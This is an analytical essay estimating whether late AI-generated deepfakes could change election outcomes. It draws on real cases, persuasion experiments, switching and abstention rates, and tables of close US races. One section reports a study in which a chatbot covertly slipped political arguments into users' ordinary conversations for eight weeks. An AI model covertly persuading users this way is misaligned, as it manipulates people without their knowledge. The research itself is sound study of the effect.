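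İnce's withdrawal almost certainly didn't change the winner in Turkey. In the first round, the incumbent, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, received 49.5%, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff, and the main opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, received 44.9%. İnce's name was still on the ballot papers, and 0.4% of voters chose him. If he had stayed in the race, he would have taken votes from the others, so Erdoğan would still have fallen short and faced Kılıçdaroğlu in a runoff. İnce's supporters could still vote in the second round, which Erdoğan won by 52.2% to 47.8%.

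The method would be more dangerous in elections without a second round, and more effective against a candidate with something to lose in private life, whatever the public thought. Łabuz and Nehring note that the attack on İnce was adapted to local conditions and his personal circumstances.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The makers of the Biden robocall paid to have a computer dial voters directly, so they didn't depend on anyone sharing it. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received a call on 21 January 2024. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who soon began hearing from confused voters. On 22 January, the day before the vote, the attorney general announced that the voice appeared to be artificial and told voters to ignore the message.

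About 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary, so the calls equaled at most a fifth of the number of voters. That is the highest reach among the cases here with a known figure, but the share of voters who heard the message was lower, since some recipients had no plans to vote and others would have hung up. Biden received about 64% as a write-in candidate and his nearest rival, Dean Phillips, about 20%. The gap of around 55,000 votes was more than twice the highest estimate of the number of calls.

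The same operation might have mattered in a close primary. If all 25,000 recipients had been Biden supporters and 2% of them had stayed home, he would have lost 500 votes, or 0.4 points. That is an upper limit for this rate of abstention, but some races are decided by smaller margins.

Far more people heard about the call than received it. Kramer, who commissioned it, claimed that he spent $500 and generated about $5 million worth of attention. Nearly all of that attention came from news reports that described the call as a fake, and learning about it that way is very different from hearing it without warning. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

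### Two fake withdrawals

False reports that a candidate had left the race appeared in the last days before two elections in 2025.

Buenos Aires voters elected half of the city's legislature on 18 May. The night before, a video appeared on X in which Mauricio Macri, a former president of Argentina, seemed to announce that his party was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and to urge people to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Accounts that supported Milei spread it. Macri and Lospennato denied it at once, and the city's electoral court ordered X to remove the posts, but the ban on campaigning just before the vote limited how the campaign could respond.

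Adorni came first with 30.1%, ahead of the center-left candidate, Leandro Santoro, with 27.4%. Lospennato was third with 15.9%. Most late polls had shown Santoro ahead, so suspicion fell on the video. For the video to have put Adorni first, about 2.8% of all voters, or 15% of those who had intended to vote for Lospennato, would have had to switch from her to him. If it had reached a fifth of her supporters overnight, three-quarters of those who saw it would have had to believe it and change their vote. A smaller effect is quite possible, but the reversal needs another explanation, such as polling error or genuine late movement between two right-wing parties.

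The stakes were also lower than the headlines suggested, because parties received seats in proportion to their votes. Adorni's list came first with 11 seats, and Santoro's won 10. The same video could have mattered more before a winner-takes-all election.

In the week of Ireland's presidential election on Friday 24 October 2025, a clip on Facebook copied the look of a bulletin by the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and imitated two of its journalists. They appeared to report that Catherine Connolly, the independent left-wing candidate who led the polls, had withdrawn and that the vote would not go ahead. Connolly called the clip a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters. Meta removed it after about six hours. By then it had nearly 30,000 views, according to press reports.

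The forgers had a real withdrawal to build on. Jim Gavin, the candidate of the governing party Fianna Fáil, had left the race on 5 October, too late to remove his name from the ballot. He still received 7% of the vote, which shows that even a real, widely known withdrawal doesn't move all of a candidate's supporters.

Connolly won 63% of the vote to Heather Humphreys's 29%, a margin of about 489,000 votes. If all 30,000 views had come from different Connolly supporters who then all stayed at home, she would have lost about 6% of that margin. The clip reached fewer than one in fifty of the people who voted. It was the clearest failure of the six cases because Connolly was popular and the clip was removed quickly.

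### The 2026 midterms

The two best-documented fakes of the American midterms came earlier than in the 48-hour scenario. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before election day, an account on X posted videos of a young man who said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, had sexually assaulted him in 2012, when Talarico was his teacher. Talarico had taught at the San Antonio school the man named, and the account used the name of a real former pupil, Zyon Lewis.

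*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, a newsletter article (Shalev, 2026), reports that the account was created in September and left unused for a month. Fifteen automated accounts shared the video together, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. By the next day the video had more than 500,000 views. Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, attributed it with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

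Checking the accusation took about a day. The fact-checking site Lead Stories telephoned the real Lewis, who said that the man in the video wasn't him and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never behaved improperly toward him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). A commercial detection program rated the two clips 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated, but Lewis's denial must have counted for more. When forgers use a real person's identity to make a story believable, that person can deny it.

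The second fake appeared on 26 October, eight days before the vote, and targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) explains that its makers took the opening seconds of a genuine local news broadcast from 21 October, in which the presenter began to introduce a report about an attack ad in the governor's race. They replaced the rest of her words with an AI voice that described sexual assault accusations by four former members of Brown's staff. The time and temperature in the corner of the screen still matched the original broadcast.

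The Gnida Project, a group of anonymous researchers, attributed the clip to Storm-1516 the day it appeared, and the media-rating company NewsGuard published its own report the next day. X suspended the account that first posted it. The Associated Press reported that the video used pictures of real people, including a former intern, Haya Akbik, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, described it as a fairly low-tech fake. X had removed the original posts of both videos by 28 October, but copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares. That many shares could affect only an exceptionally close race.

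Releasing a fake early made some sense in Texas. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that the video appeared a day after early voting opened, when almost all votes had yet to be cast. By the last weekend, about two-thirds of the votes were in. The forgers may have timed the video to early voting, or they may only have wanted to start a rumor while voters were paying attention.

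Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat Texans have elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). The video therefore didn't decide the race, though it may have lost him some votes.

Other AI fakes from the campaign don't fit the scenario of a late recording of a candidate. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes an online campaign against Democrats that used imitations of famous people. Two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees attributed it to Russia. A false endorsement relies on a celebrity's reputation and usually gives voters no new reason to think badly of a candidate. The false election-day claims reported in PBS News' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) were about irregularities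 at the polls, and election officials were in a position to answer them.

### What these cases imply for reach

The known audiences are much smaller than 30% of the people yet to vote. In Ireland the figure was under 2%. It was larger in New Hampshire, at most about 20%, because the forger paid to reach people directly. The half-million views of the Talarico video equaled less than 3% of the number of registered voters in Texas, and some came from people outside the state, repeat viewers or automated accounts. Even if the video eventually reached 5% of those who voted, and half of them had planned to vote for Talarico, he would have lost only about 0.15 points at the switching and abstention rates used earlier.

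If the fake released two days before an American election has a reach of 5%, and every other value stays the same, the shift falls from 0.38 points to 0.06. Elections with large electorates are rarely close enough for a shift that small to change the result. Forgers can reach more people by buying phone calls or advertisements, or by finding a politician or broadcaster to repeat the story.

View counts can also understate reach. They miss copies that people download and send to friends, and people who hear the accusation from someone else. Journalists learn about fakes mainly from public posts, so a recording that circulated only in private groups during the last night of a campaign might be missing from all of these records. This uncertainty matters most for Slovakia, where the recording spread through Telegram and through politicians with their own audiences, and its reach could have been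 5% or 50%.

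## What a fabrication does to the voters who see it

A fake that reaches half the voters affects the vote count only if some of them switch their vote or abstain because of it. Usually they must believe it, think worse of the target and feel strongly enough to act on that opinion. Researchers have run many experiments on belief and opinion, but they can rarely observe the vote itself, which the switching and abstention rates (s and a) describe.

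### Do viewers believe it?

In the autumn of 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real news stories to test whether deepfakes fool people more often than older kinds of fake (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, 2025). Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination earlier that year, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or a written story. The researchers made the deepfake with a professional actor and industry partners. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024).

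In a second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes from a feed of eight news videos. The more sensational a fake was, the more people spotted it. Only 21% spotted a short clip in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. The fakes that would do the most damage are therefore the hardest to get people to believe. The Trump clip was close to a fake withdrawal, which suggests that very well-known candidates have some protection against that tactic. But the researchers had asked people to look for fakes, and a voter glancing at a phone on election morning would have no such prompt.

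Video tools have improved greatly since 2020. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (2026), Amacher, Banner and colleagues showed each of 632 Americans a short video for or against an invented federal housing measure, with either a real or an AI-generated speaker. Students at Utah Valley University had made the videos with publicly available software. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form opinions, and revealed that the video might be a deepfake only after they had watched it. Of the people who had watched an AI-generated speaker, 16.4% called the video a deepfake, 58.7% thought it was real and the rest were unsure. Banner said that detection was significantly better in the team's study two years earlier, according to KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026).

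Viewers' mistakes in the Utah study came more from guessing than from gullibility. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports that they recognised the real videos as real only about half the time. "Deepfake" made up 19.3% of the answers across all the videos, so people must have suspected the real speakers slightly more often than the artificial ones. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who knew nothing about them. Very confident viewers of the AI-generated videos were wrong more than three times as often as they were right.

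Viewers did not know the speakers, so they had no familiar voice or known opinions to compare them with. The study is therefore a better guide to fakes like the Talarico video, in which an unknown man made an accusation, than to a false recording of a candidate.

Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues (2026), students at Maastricht University, got a similar result with clips from two 2025 video generators, Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora. Each participant judged 20 clips, some real and some generated. Overall, participants were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The clips had no sound and no political content, and the participants were whoever the students could easily recruit.

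If the content is plausible, probably about half of the people who attentively watch a fake made with current tools will accept it until someone tells them otherwise. Few of them can tell from the picture alone that it is fake. The target is protected mainly by viewers' sense of what that politician would say.

### Do they think worse of the target?

A fake can do harm even when viewers don't believe it. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a manipulated video. In the American fake, the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. In the Dutch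 one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme speech against immigration. The researchers surveyed all participants three times over a week in 2021.

Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their ratings of Pelosi and Buma still fell. A point-by-point fact-check, which some participants read straight after watching, made them even less likely to believe the video but did not restore the politician's rating. A warning beforehand about how to spot false news had almost no effect.

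Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politician, because those who disliked Pelosi or Buma already rated them very low. A fake that spreads from a politician's opponents to supporters therefore reaches the people whose opinions it can change most.

These results are averages, so the minority who believed the fake could have caused the whole fall in the politician's ratings, even if those who recognised it didn't change their view. Two other findings count against that explanation. In an earlier experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, an implausible fake of a prominent Democrat was less credible than a plausible one but hurt the politician more. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, which covers three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, participants watched deepfakes of people confessing to crimes or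 moral wrongs. Many judged the person guilty despite a warning that the video was fake, including some who said they believed the warning. But participants knew nothing about the person beyond the confession, whereas voters know much more about a candidate.

Attacking the supposed source may not help either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In one, a voiceover introduced the witness in a deepfake either as a respected local doctor or as someone less trustworthy. Discrediting the witness did not make a plain warning that the video was fake any more effective.

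Other estimates of the damage vary widely. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), an experiment with 443 people, found that homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals planted false memories of the events and in some cases cut stated willingness to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but were not consistently more effective than plain text. In the Warren experiment, the deepfake video lowered opinions of her, but not significantly more than an ordinary attack ad did. Campaign ads are a useful comparison because researchers have tested so many of them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) puts their typical effect on a candidate's favorability as equivalent to about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

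Amacher and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that deepfakes change opinions as effectively as real videos. They measured how far each person's answer moved in either direction, so someone who turned against the speaker's position counted the same as someone who was won over. Everyone also watched a video, so the study had no comparison group to show how much people's answers change when they answer the same question twice without watching one.

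### Fading, when the vote is tomorrow

In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. Fading at that rate would help a candidate with two weeks left before election day, but it offers little protection to one with two days left. Someone who watches the fake while queuing at a polling station, or just before posting a ballot, may vote before the damage has faded at all.

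Velez and colleagues found weak evidence that recent exposure has a larger effect. Their study, described below, used a chatbot that slipped political arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks. The effect across all participants was 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary between people). It was 0.059 among those who gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the week before the final survey, and 0.099 among those who did so in the last 24 hours. The researchers made these comparisons after seeing the data, and people who gave the chatbot an opening the day before the survey may differ from the others.

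The earlier comparison of release dates assumed that a rebuttal removes three-quarters of the effect of a fake released ten days before the vote. The Pelosi and Buma experiment supports that fraction but suggests that ratings recovered with time and not because of the fact-check. A campaign that proves a recording false within an hour may therefore still lose votes that day.

American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even worse of her, so in a real campaign a clip's effect could fade more slowly if it keeps reappearing in people's feeds. But supporters in the experiment did not hear their own party denounce the dirty trick. In a real election, such a denunciation might repair some of the damage at once or even bring out extra voters.

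### Why experiments overstate lost votes

Candidates sometimes blame a deepfake for their defeat. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) mentions a Louisiana mayoral candidate who said a deepfake ad was one reason he lost. Losing candidates have an interest in making this claim, as winners do in denying it, so better evidence has to come from experiments that track how participants vote.

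*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combines the results of many experiments on how voters react to learning that a politician is corrupt. In survey experiments, where people say how they would vote, this information lowered support for the politician by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments, where researchers gave real voters the information before real elections, the average drop was zero.

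Some of this gap comes from what a survey leaves out. Respondents give up nothing by saying they would reject a corrupt politician, and saying so makes a good impression. A voter in a real election may have to accept a worse school policy, or a party they have always opposed, to punish the same politician. A survey also guarantees that people pay attention, and they give their verdict a minute later, before anyone has argued the other side.

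Incerti also warns that the field experiments may understate the true effect, because they typically use leaflets or text messages that many people never read. A recording of a candidate confessing to a crime would be much harder to ignore. But this objection is partly about reach, which the formula already counts separately as r. For s and a, the relevant number is the effect on people who received the message.

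Other field experiments also suggest that a fabrication would change few votes. Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Analysis*, pooled a coordinated set of experiments in several countries that informed voters about their politicians' performance. They found no overall effect on how people voted, no strong effect on turnout, and some sign that bad news may raise it. But EGAP's *Brief 17* describes a 2009 experiment in twelve Mexican municipalities, in which researchers gave randomly chosen polling precincts information about corruption. Turnout fell in those precincts, and challengers lost votes as well as the governing party. If a scandal makes all politicians look bad, some voters stay at home instead of switching, which puts more of the damage in a than in s.

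The best evidence on persuasion just before an election comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which combines 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and ads, and reports nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before an American general election raised a candidate's vote share among the people contacted by 0.13 points on average, with a range of −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that a campaign persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

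If half of the people contacted would otherwise have backed the opponent, these figures imply a switching rate (s) of about 0.26%, or 1.1% at the top of the range. Inattention can't explain the low average. Most of the nine new experiments used face-to-face conversations, so the voters received the message, and nearly all of these experiments also found no effect on whom people supported on election day.

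Campaign contact more than two months before a general election seemed to change minds by about 2 points when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect was gone by election day. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to voters having heard the arguments by the last weeks and settled on the party they usually support. The evidence on fading suggests that late fabrications have an advantage, because a bad impression formed in the last days has no time to wear off, but general-election voters are also hardest to persuade then.

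A serious objection to applying this to fakes is that campaigns mostly repeat what voters already know, whereas a fake adds something new, such as a confession or a secret deal. Kalla and Broockman's theory allows for this difference, since it attributes the tiny effects to voters having already absorbed the available information. They also cite an exception, a mailing that told carefully selected voters about a candidate's unpopular position and moved the vote by about 4 points. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), they describe a group that used early experiments to find persuadable voters and gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state.

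But those campaigns chose their audience very carefully. A fake that spreads through strangers' feeds reaches whoever happens to be there, including many people who would never change their vote. New information isn't enough either, because the corruption experiments gave voters information that was both new and damaging, and the average effect was still zero. So the exceptions set a rough upper limit on a fake's effect, which a forger could approach only by finding the right voters.

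Party loyalty seems to provide much of the protection. In ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow, contact moved the result by 3.2 points on average. In primaries the average was 4.5 points, but it comes from only seven estimates and its range includes zero. A fake may therefore change considerably more votes in a primary than in November.

### What eight weeks of hidden persuasion did

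Velez and colleagues measured survey and real-world effects on the same topic with participants from the same pool. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

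Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the issue had been on the ballot, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

Much of the difference arose because, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic. But the effect on those who did was only 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot's hidden mentions were short, and people who received more of them were no more persuaded.

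A shocking recording differs from the open conversation, which was tailored to the user and concerned an issue on which Americans have no strong party line to follow. The recording certainly gets more attention than a remark about basic income, but most people still come across a fake in passing, as they did the chatbot's hidden remarks, and the fake has to persuade them to abandon a candidate they had already chosen. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a high-profile election, but say that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close one.

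Results from a chatbot study give one way to discount survey figures. If real exposure has about a fifth of the effect of a survey experiment, the largest drop in the homemade deepfake study would fall from 20% to 4%. This estimate is rough because it applies the chatbot study's ratio to a different kind of message and starts from the most extreme result.

### A true scandal dismissed as fake

Late fakes can also help a politician who has done something wrong. Once voters know that anyone can invent a recording, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage Chesney and Citron called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal and then saw a politician's response. Falsely calling the story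 fake raised support for the politician among both opponents and supporters, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. These false claims worked against written reports but were far less believable against video.

That difference matters because video was no more credible than text in the Warren experiment. Video may not fool more people at first, but it seems harder to deny afterwards, even for an innocent target.

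Partisans often doubt real footage that hurts their own side. In the second of the 2020 experiments, half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed that a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president was authentic. A candidate who falsely denies a real recording therefore mainly has to persuade his own supporters, who are the most willing to believe him and the only voters he can lose.

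Suppose that an authentic recording comes out two days before the vote and would cost the candidate V points if nobody disputed it. He calls it a deepfake, experts can't settle the question in time, and only a share k of the damage remains. If his lead without the scandal would have been L, the denial wins him the election when

kV < L < V

Suppose a candidate leads by 1.5 points (L) before a damaging but true story comes out. If admitting the truth reduces his margin by 2 points (V), he loses by 0.5 points. If denying it limits the damage to 60% of that (k = 0.6), he wins by 0.3 points. His lie then changes the result, even though nobody fabricated anything.

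The assault in Montana shows that dismissing a real recording as fake would fail when witnesses can confirm what happened. Greg Gianforte's campaign at first blamed the reporter, but a *Guardian* audio recording and a Fox News crew who had been in the room contradicted that account. In 2017 few people would have taken a claim of voice cloning seriously. Today a candidate might try it, and the witnesses' accounts would matter more than the audio.

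The liar's dividend figures come from surveys, so they probably overstate how many votes a false denial saves, for the same reasons surveys overstate how many votes a candidate loses to a scandal. Doubt about recordings also helps an honest candidate deny a fabrication, which is one reason to keep the estimates of s and a low.

### Values for s and a

The table gives three sets of values for a damaging fake about a candidate in a partisan general election. They apply to the target's supporters who have seen the fake and not yet voted, and they account for ordinary denials. The fourth column shows how much the gap between the candidates changes among the people reached if half of them would have backed the target.

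| Case | Switch to the rival (s) | Abstain or choose a minor candidate (a) | Shift among those reached | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25% | 0% | 0.25 points | Best estimate for campaign contact near an election |
| Middle | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.75 points | Somewhat less than the Comey letter's most plausible effect |
| High | 3% | 2% | 4 points | The largest poll-based estimates for the letter |

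The low value could reasonably be zero, given the corruption experiments, and a fake that backfires would give negative rates. The middle value is above the average for campaign contact because a recording can give voters new and shocking information, but below the estimate for the Comey letter because the letter was genuine. Together, the middle rates produce a quarter of the shift in the earlier example, which used 2% for both rates.

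The abstention rate is the least certain of these numbers. A disappointed supporter can stay at home more easily than vote for the other party, which is a reason to make a larger than s. But the field experiments found no consistent fall in turnout, and McCrary found no detectable change in turnout after the letter, so the two rates are equal in the middle case.

The number of people still open to persuasion limits how high the rates can go. In the last two elections, between 6% and 17% of American voters said they had decided in the final week. If one in ten of the target's remaining supporters were open to changing their minds, the middle values would require the fake to sway one in ten of them. The high values would require it to sway half, which only an unusually convincing fake could do in a contest where most voters identify with a party.

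Rates could exceed the high case in some contests, including primaries. The 7-point shift among Montana's election-day voters implies that 2s + a was about 14%, though the news there was true. Fake withdrawals need separate treatment because they can reduce a candidate's vote even if nobody thinks any worse of the candidate. If one in ten supporters believed the news and half of those acted on it before hearing a denial, s and a would add up to 5%, as in the high case.

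## How close elections are

At the middle estimates of switching and abstention, a fake moves the gap by 0.75 points among the people it reaches. So even if it reached every voter before anyone had voted, it could change the winner only where the target would otherwise have won by less than 0.75 points. Few contests are that close, but large countries hold so many that every election year includes some.

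### How often margins are small

In 2003 the economists Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter examined more than 56,000 American elections, going back to 1898. The median winning margin was 22 points in races for Congress and 25 in races for state legislatures. Of more than 16,000 congressional races, one was decided by a single vote, in Buffalo in 1910. Of about 40,000 state legislative races, seven were decided by a single vote and two were tied.

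Single votes decide elections more often where electorates are tiny. Four members of New Hampshire's 400-seat House won by one vote in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). The largest contest with a single-digit margin in the records of Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, is the 2020 race for Iowa's 2nd congressional district, which was decided by six votes out of 393,922.

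A fake can move hundreds or thousands of votes, so the share of contests within a point or two is more useful than the share within one vote. The table shows the share within a point or two for recent American elections.

| Contests | Number | Under 1 point | Under 2 points | Under 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 2018 | 434 | 8 | 18 | 44 |
| House, 2022 | 435 | 9 | 15 | 40 |
| House, 2024 | 435 | 6 | 11 | 38 |
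| All three House elections | 1,304 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| Senate, 2018 to 2024 | 137 | 3.6% | 7.3% | 16% |
| Governors, 2018 and 2022 | 72 | 2.8% | 6.9% | 18% |

The 2018 figures come from Ballotpedia's *Margin of victory analysis for the 2018 congressional elections*, which leaves out one uncertified race. The 2022 figures come from Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2022*, which used early results. Ballotpedia later lowered its count of races decided by less than 5 points to 38. The first and last 2024 figures come from Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election*, and the middle one comes from Ellis (2025).

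Close House races have become more common. Inside Elections found that at least 68 finished within 10 points in every election since 2018, while only one of the previous ten elections had that many. In 2016, only 17 finished within 5 points.

Races in British constituencies are closer than those in American House districts. In the 2024 general election about 115 of 650 seats, or 18%, had a majority under 5 points, up from 67 in 2019. Labour won Hendon, in north London, by 15 votes.

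American elections decided by less than 5 points are spread quite evenly across that range. Each one-point band contains a little under 2% of House races and about 3.5% of races for senator and governor. A fake that shifts the margin half as much can therefore change about half as many results.

### The closest races of 2026

Democrats won the national House vote in November 2026 by 14 points, but many individual races were close. At least twelve House races and one Senate race finished within 2 points. Most of the figures below are unofficial and come from two lists by The Green Papers, a website that compiles American election results: *2026 Close Contests Summary* and *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*. The figures for North Carolina's 5th and 10th districts are the counts before their recounts, as reported in *How Do Election Recounts Work* (Greene, 2026).

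| Contest | Winner's party | Margin in points | Margin in votes | Switches needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota 1st | Democratic | 0.10 | 317 | 159 |
| North Carolina 5th | Democratic | About 0.1 | Just over 300 | About 150 |
| Florida 7th | Republican | 0.50 | 1,631 | 816 |
| North Carolina 7th | Republican | 0.70 | 2,270 | 1,136 |
| Florida 26th | Republican | 0.74 | 1,704 | 853 |
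| North Carolina 10th | Republican | Under 1 | About 2,500 | About 1,250 |
| South Carolina 2nd | Republican | 0.99 | 2,926 | 1,464 |
| Louisiana, Senate | Republican | 1.76 | 25,797 | 12,899 |
| Arkansas 2nd | Republican | 1.77 | 4,423 | 2,212 |
| Michigan 4th | Democratic | 1.77 | 6,504 | 3,253 |
| New York 21st | Republican | 1.81 | 5,129 | 2,565 |
| Colorado 3rd | Republican | 1.90 | 6,308 | 3,155 |
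| Texas 2nd | Republican | 1.97 | 5,581 | 2,791 |

In Minnesota's 1st district, the state-certified count put the Democrat, Jake Johnson, 322 votes ahead of the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, out of about 326,000 (CBS News, *Rep. Brad Finstad requests hand recount in Minnesota's 1st District*). A hand recount that ended on 3 December narrowed the gap to 317 (ABC News, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount*, 2026). The campaigns had challenged 152 ballots, which a state board will review on 8 December (MPR News, *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat*, 2026). Finstad would still lose if the board gave him all of them.

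If 159 of Johnson's voters had chosen Finstad instead, Finstad would have kept the seat. Suppose someone had released a fake about Johnson two days before the vote, and that 43% of the district's votes were already in, as they were nationally. About 185,000 people would still have been left to vote. At the middle rates, the fake would have needed to reach about 42,000 of them, or 23%, to change the result. Half of those reached would have been Johnson supporters, of whom about 106 would have switched to Finstad and another 106 abstained. That reach is slightly above the highest known for any late AI fake, the New Hampshire robocall. At the high rates, reaching about 8,000 people would have been enough.

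A forger would also have had to choose this district in advance. Finstad had won it by nearly 17 points in 2024, and few forecasters expected a close race. In South Carolina's 2nd district, a Democrat who had raised only $29,039 came within a point of a long-serving incumbent. Close races are easier to predict in ordinary years. All of the closest House races of 2024 were on the usual lists of competitive seats, but in 2022 the national Democratic party made little effort in two of the five closest. A forger who targets only prominent contests will miss some that a small shift could change.

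### Winning a seat and winning control

Changing who holds one seat rarely changes who governs. Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats in 2026, with two Louisiana run-offs due on 12 December. A majority is 218, so at least 43 of those wins would have had to be losses to deny them control. Democrats and allied independents will hold 56 Senate seats. Six results would have had to change to leave them without control, because a Republican vice president breaks ties.

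In 2018, Democrats won 235 House seats, so Republicans would have needed to overturn 18 of those results to keep control. The 18th-closest Democratic win was by 4.5 points. A fake about one candidate could not have flipped 18 seats, and a nationwide fabrication would have needed to move the margin by more than 4.5 points across those districts.

In 2024, by contrast, control of the House depended on three seats. Republicans won Iowa's 1st district by 799 votes, Colorado's 8th by 2,448 and Pennsylvania's 7th by 4,062. Fewer than 3,700 people switching their votes in the right places would have given Democrats the majority. Even then, a forger would have needed a separate fake to succeed in each district, or one fake about a national figure that shifted the margin in all three by about a point.

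Control of a state legislature can depend on far fewer people. The 2024 election left the Minnesota House tied at 67 seats each, and in District 54A the Democratic incumbent led by 14 votes both before and after the recount (Minnesota Secretary of State's *State Canvassing Board Approves Amended Canvassing Report for the 2024 General Election* (2024)). Eight voters switching sides there would have given Republicans a majority. A fake could change the result of such a race with a tiny audience, but that audience has to be in the district, and strangers sharing a clip online rarely target a single district.

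### Presidential elections

American presidential elections are more exposed to a late fake than contests for control of a chamber of Congress. The same two candidates are on the ballot in every deciding state, so one fake about either could affect all of those states at once. The table shows the smallest group of states that would have changed each of the four closest recent results by voting the other way.

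| Election | Deciding states | Combined margin | Widest margin among them | National popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Florida | 537 votes | 0.01 points | Loser ahead by 0.5 |
| 2016 | Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 77,744 votes | 0.8 points | Loser ahead by 2.1 |
| 2020 | Arizona, Georgia, Wisconsin | 42,918 votes | 0.6 points | Winner ahead by 4.5 |
| 2024 | Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | 229,766 votes | 1.7 points | Winner ahead by 1.5 |

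If Trump had won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020, he and Biden would have tied at 269 electoral votes each. The House would then have chosen the president, with one vote for each state's delegation, and Republicans controlled most delegations.

These elections were harder to overturn than their combined margins suggest. Although 42,918 votes is a tiny share of the 158 million cast in 2020, a fake that moved votes across the whole country would have moved nearly all of them in states that were not close. The widest margin among the deciding states is a better guide, because a national fake has to shift the margin by at least that much in each of them. A one-point shift against the winner, about the most plausible lasting effect of the Comey letter, would have changed the result in 2000 and 2016 and forced a tie in 2020, but it would not have been enough in 2024.

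### Thresholds other than first place

A candidate can lead the first vote and still lose the election. In November 2020 Senator David Perdue of Georgia led Jon Ossoff by 1.8 points, but state law required a majority and Perdue had 49.7%. About 13,500 more votes would have re-elected him. He lost the run-off in January by 1.2 points, and Democrats took control of the Senate. A fake that lowered Perdue's share by 0.3 points in November could have had the same effect as one that lowered it by 1.8.

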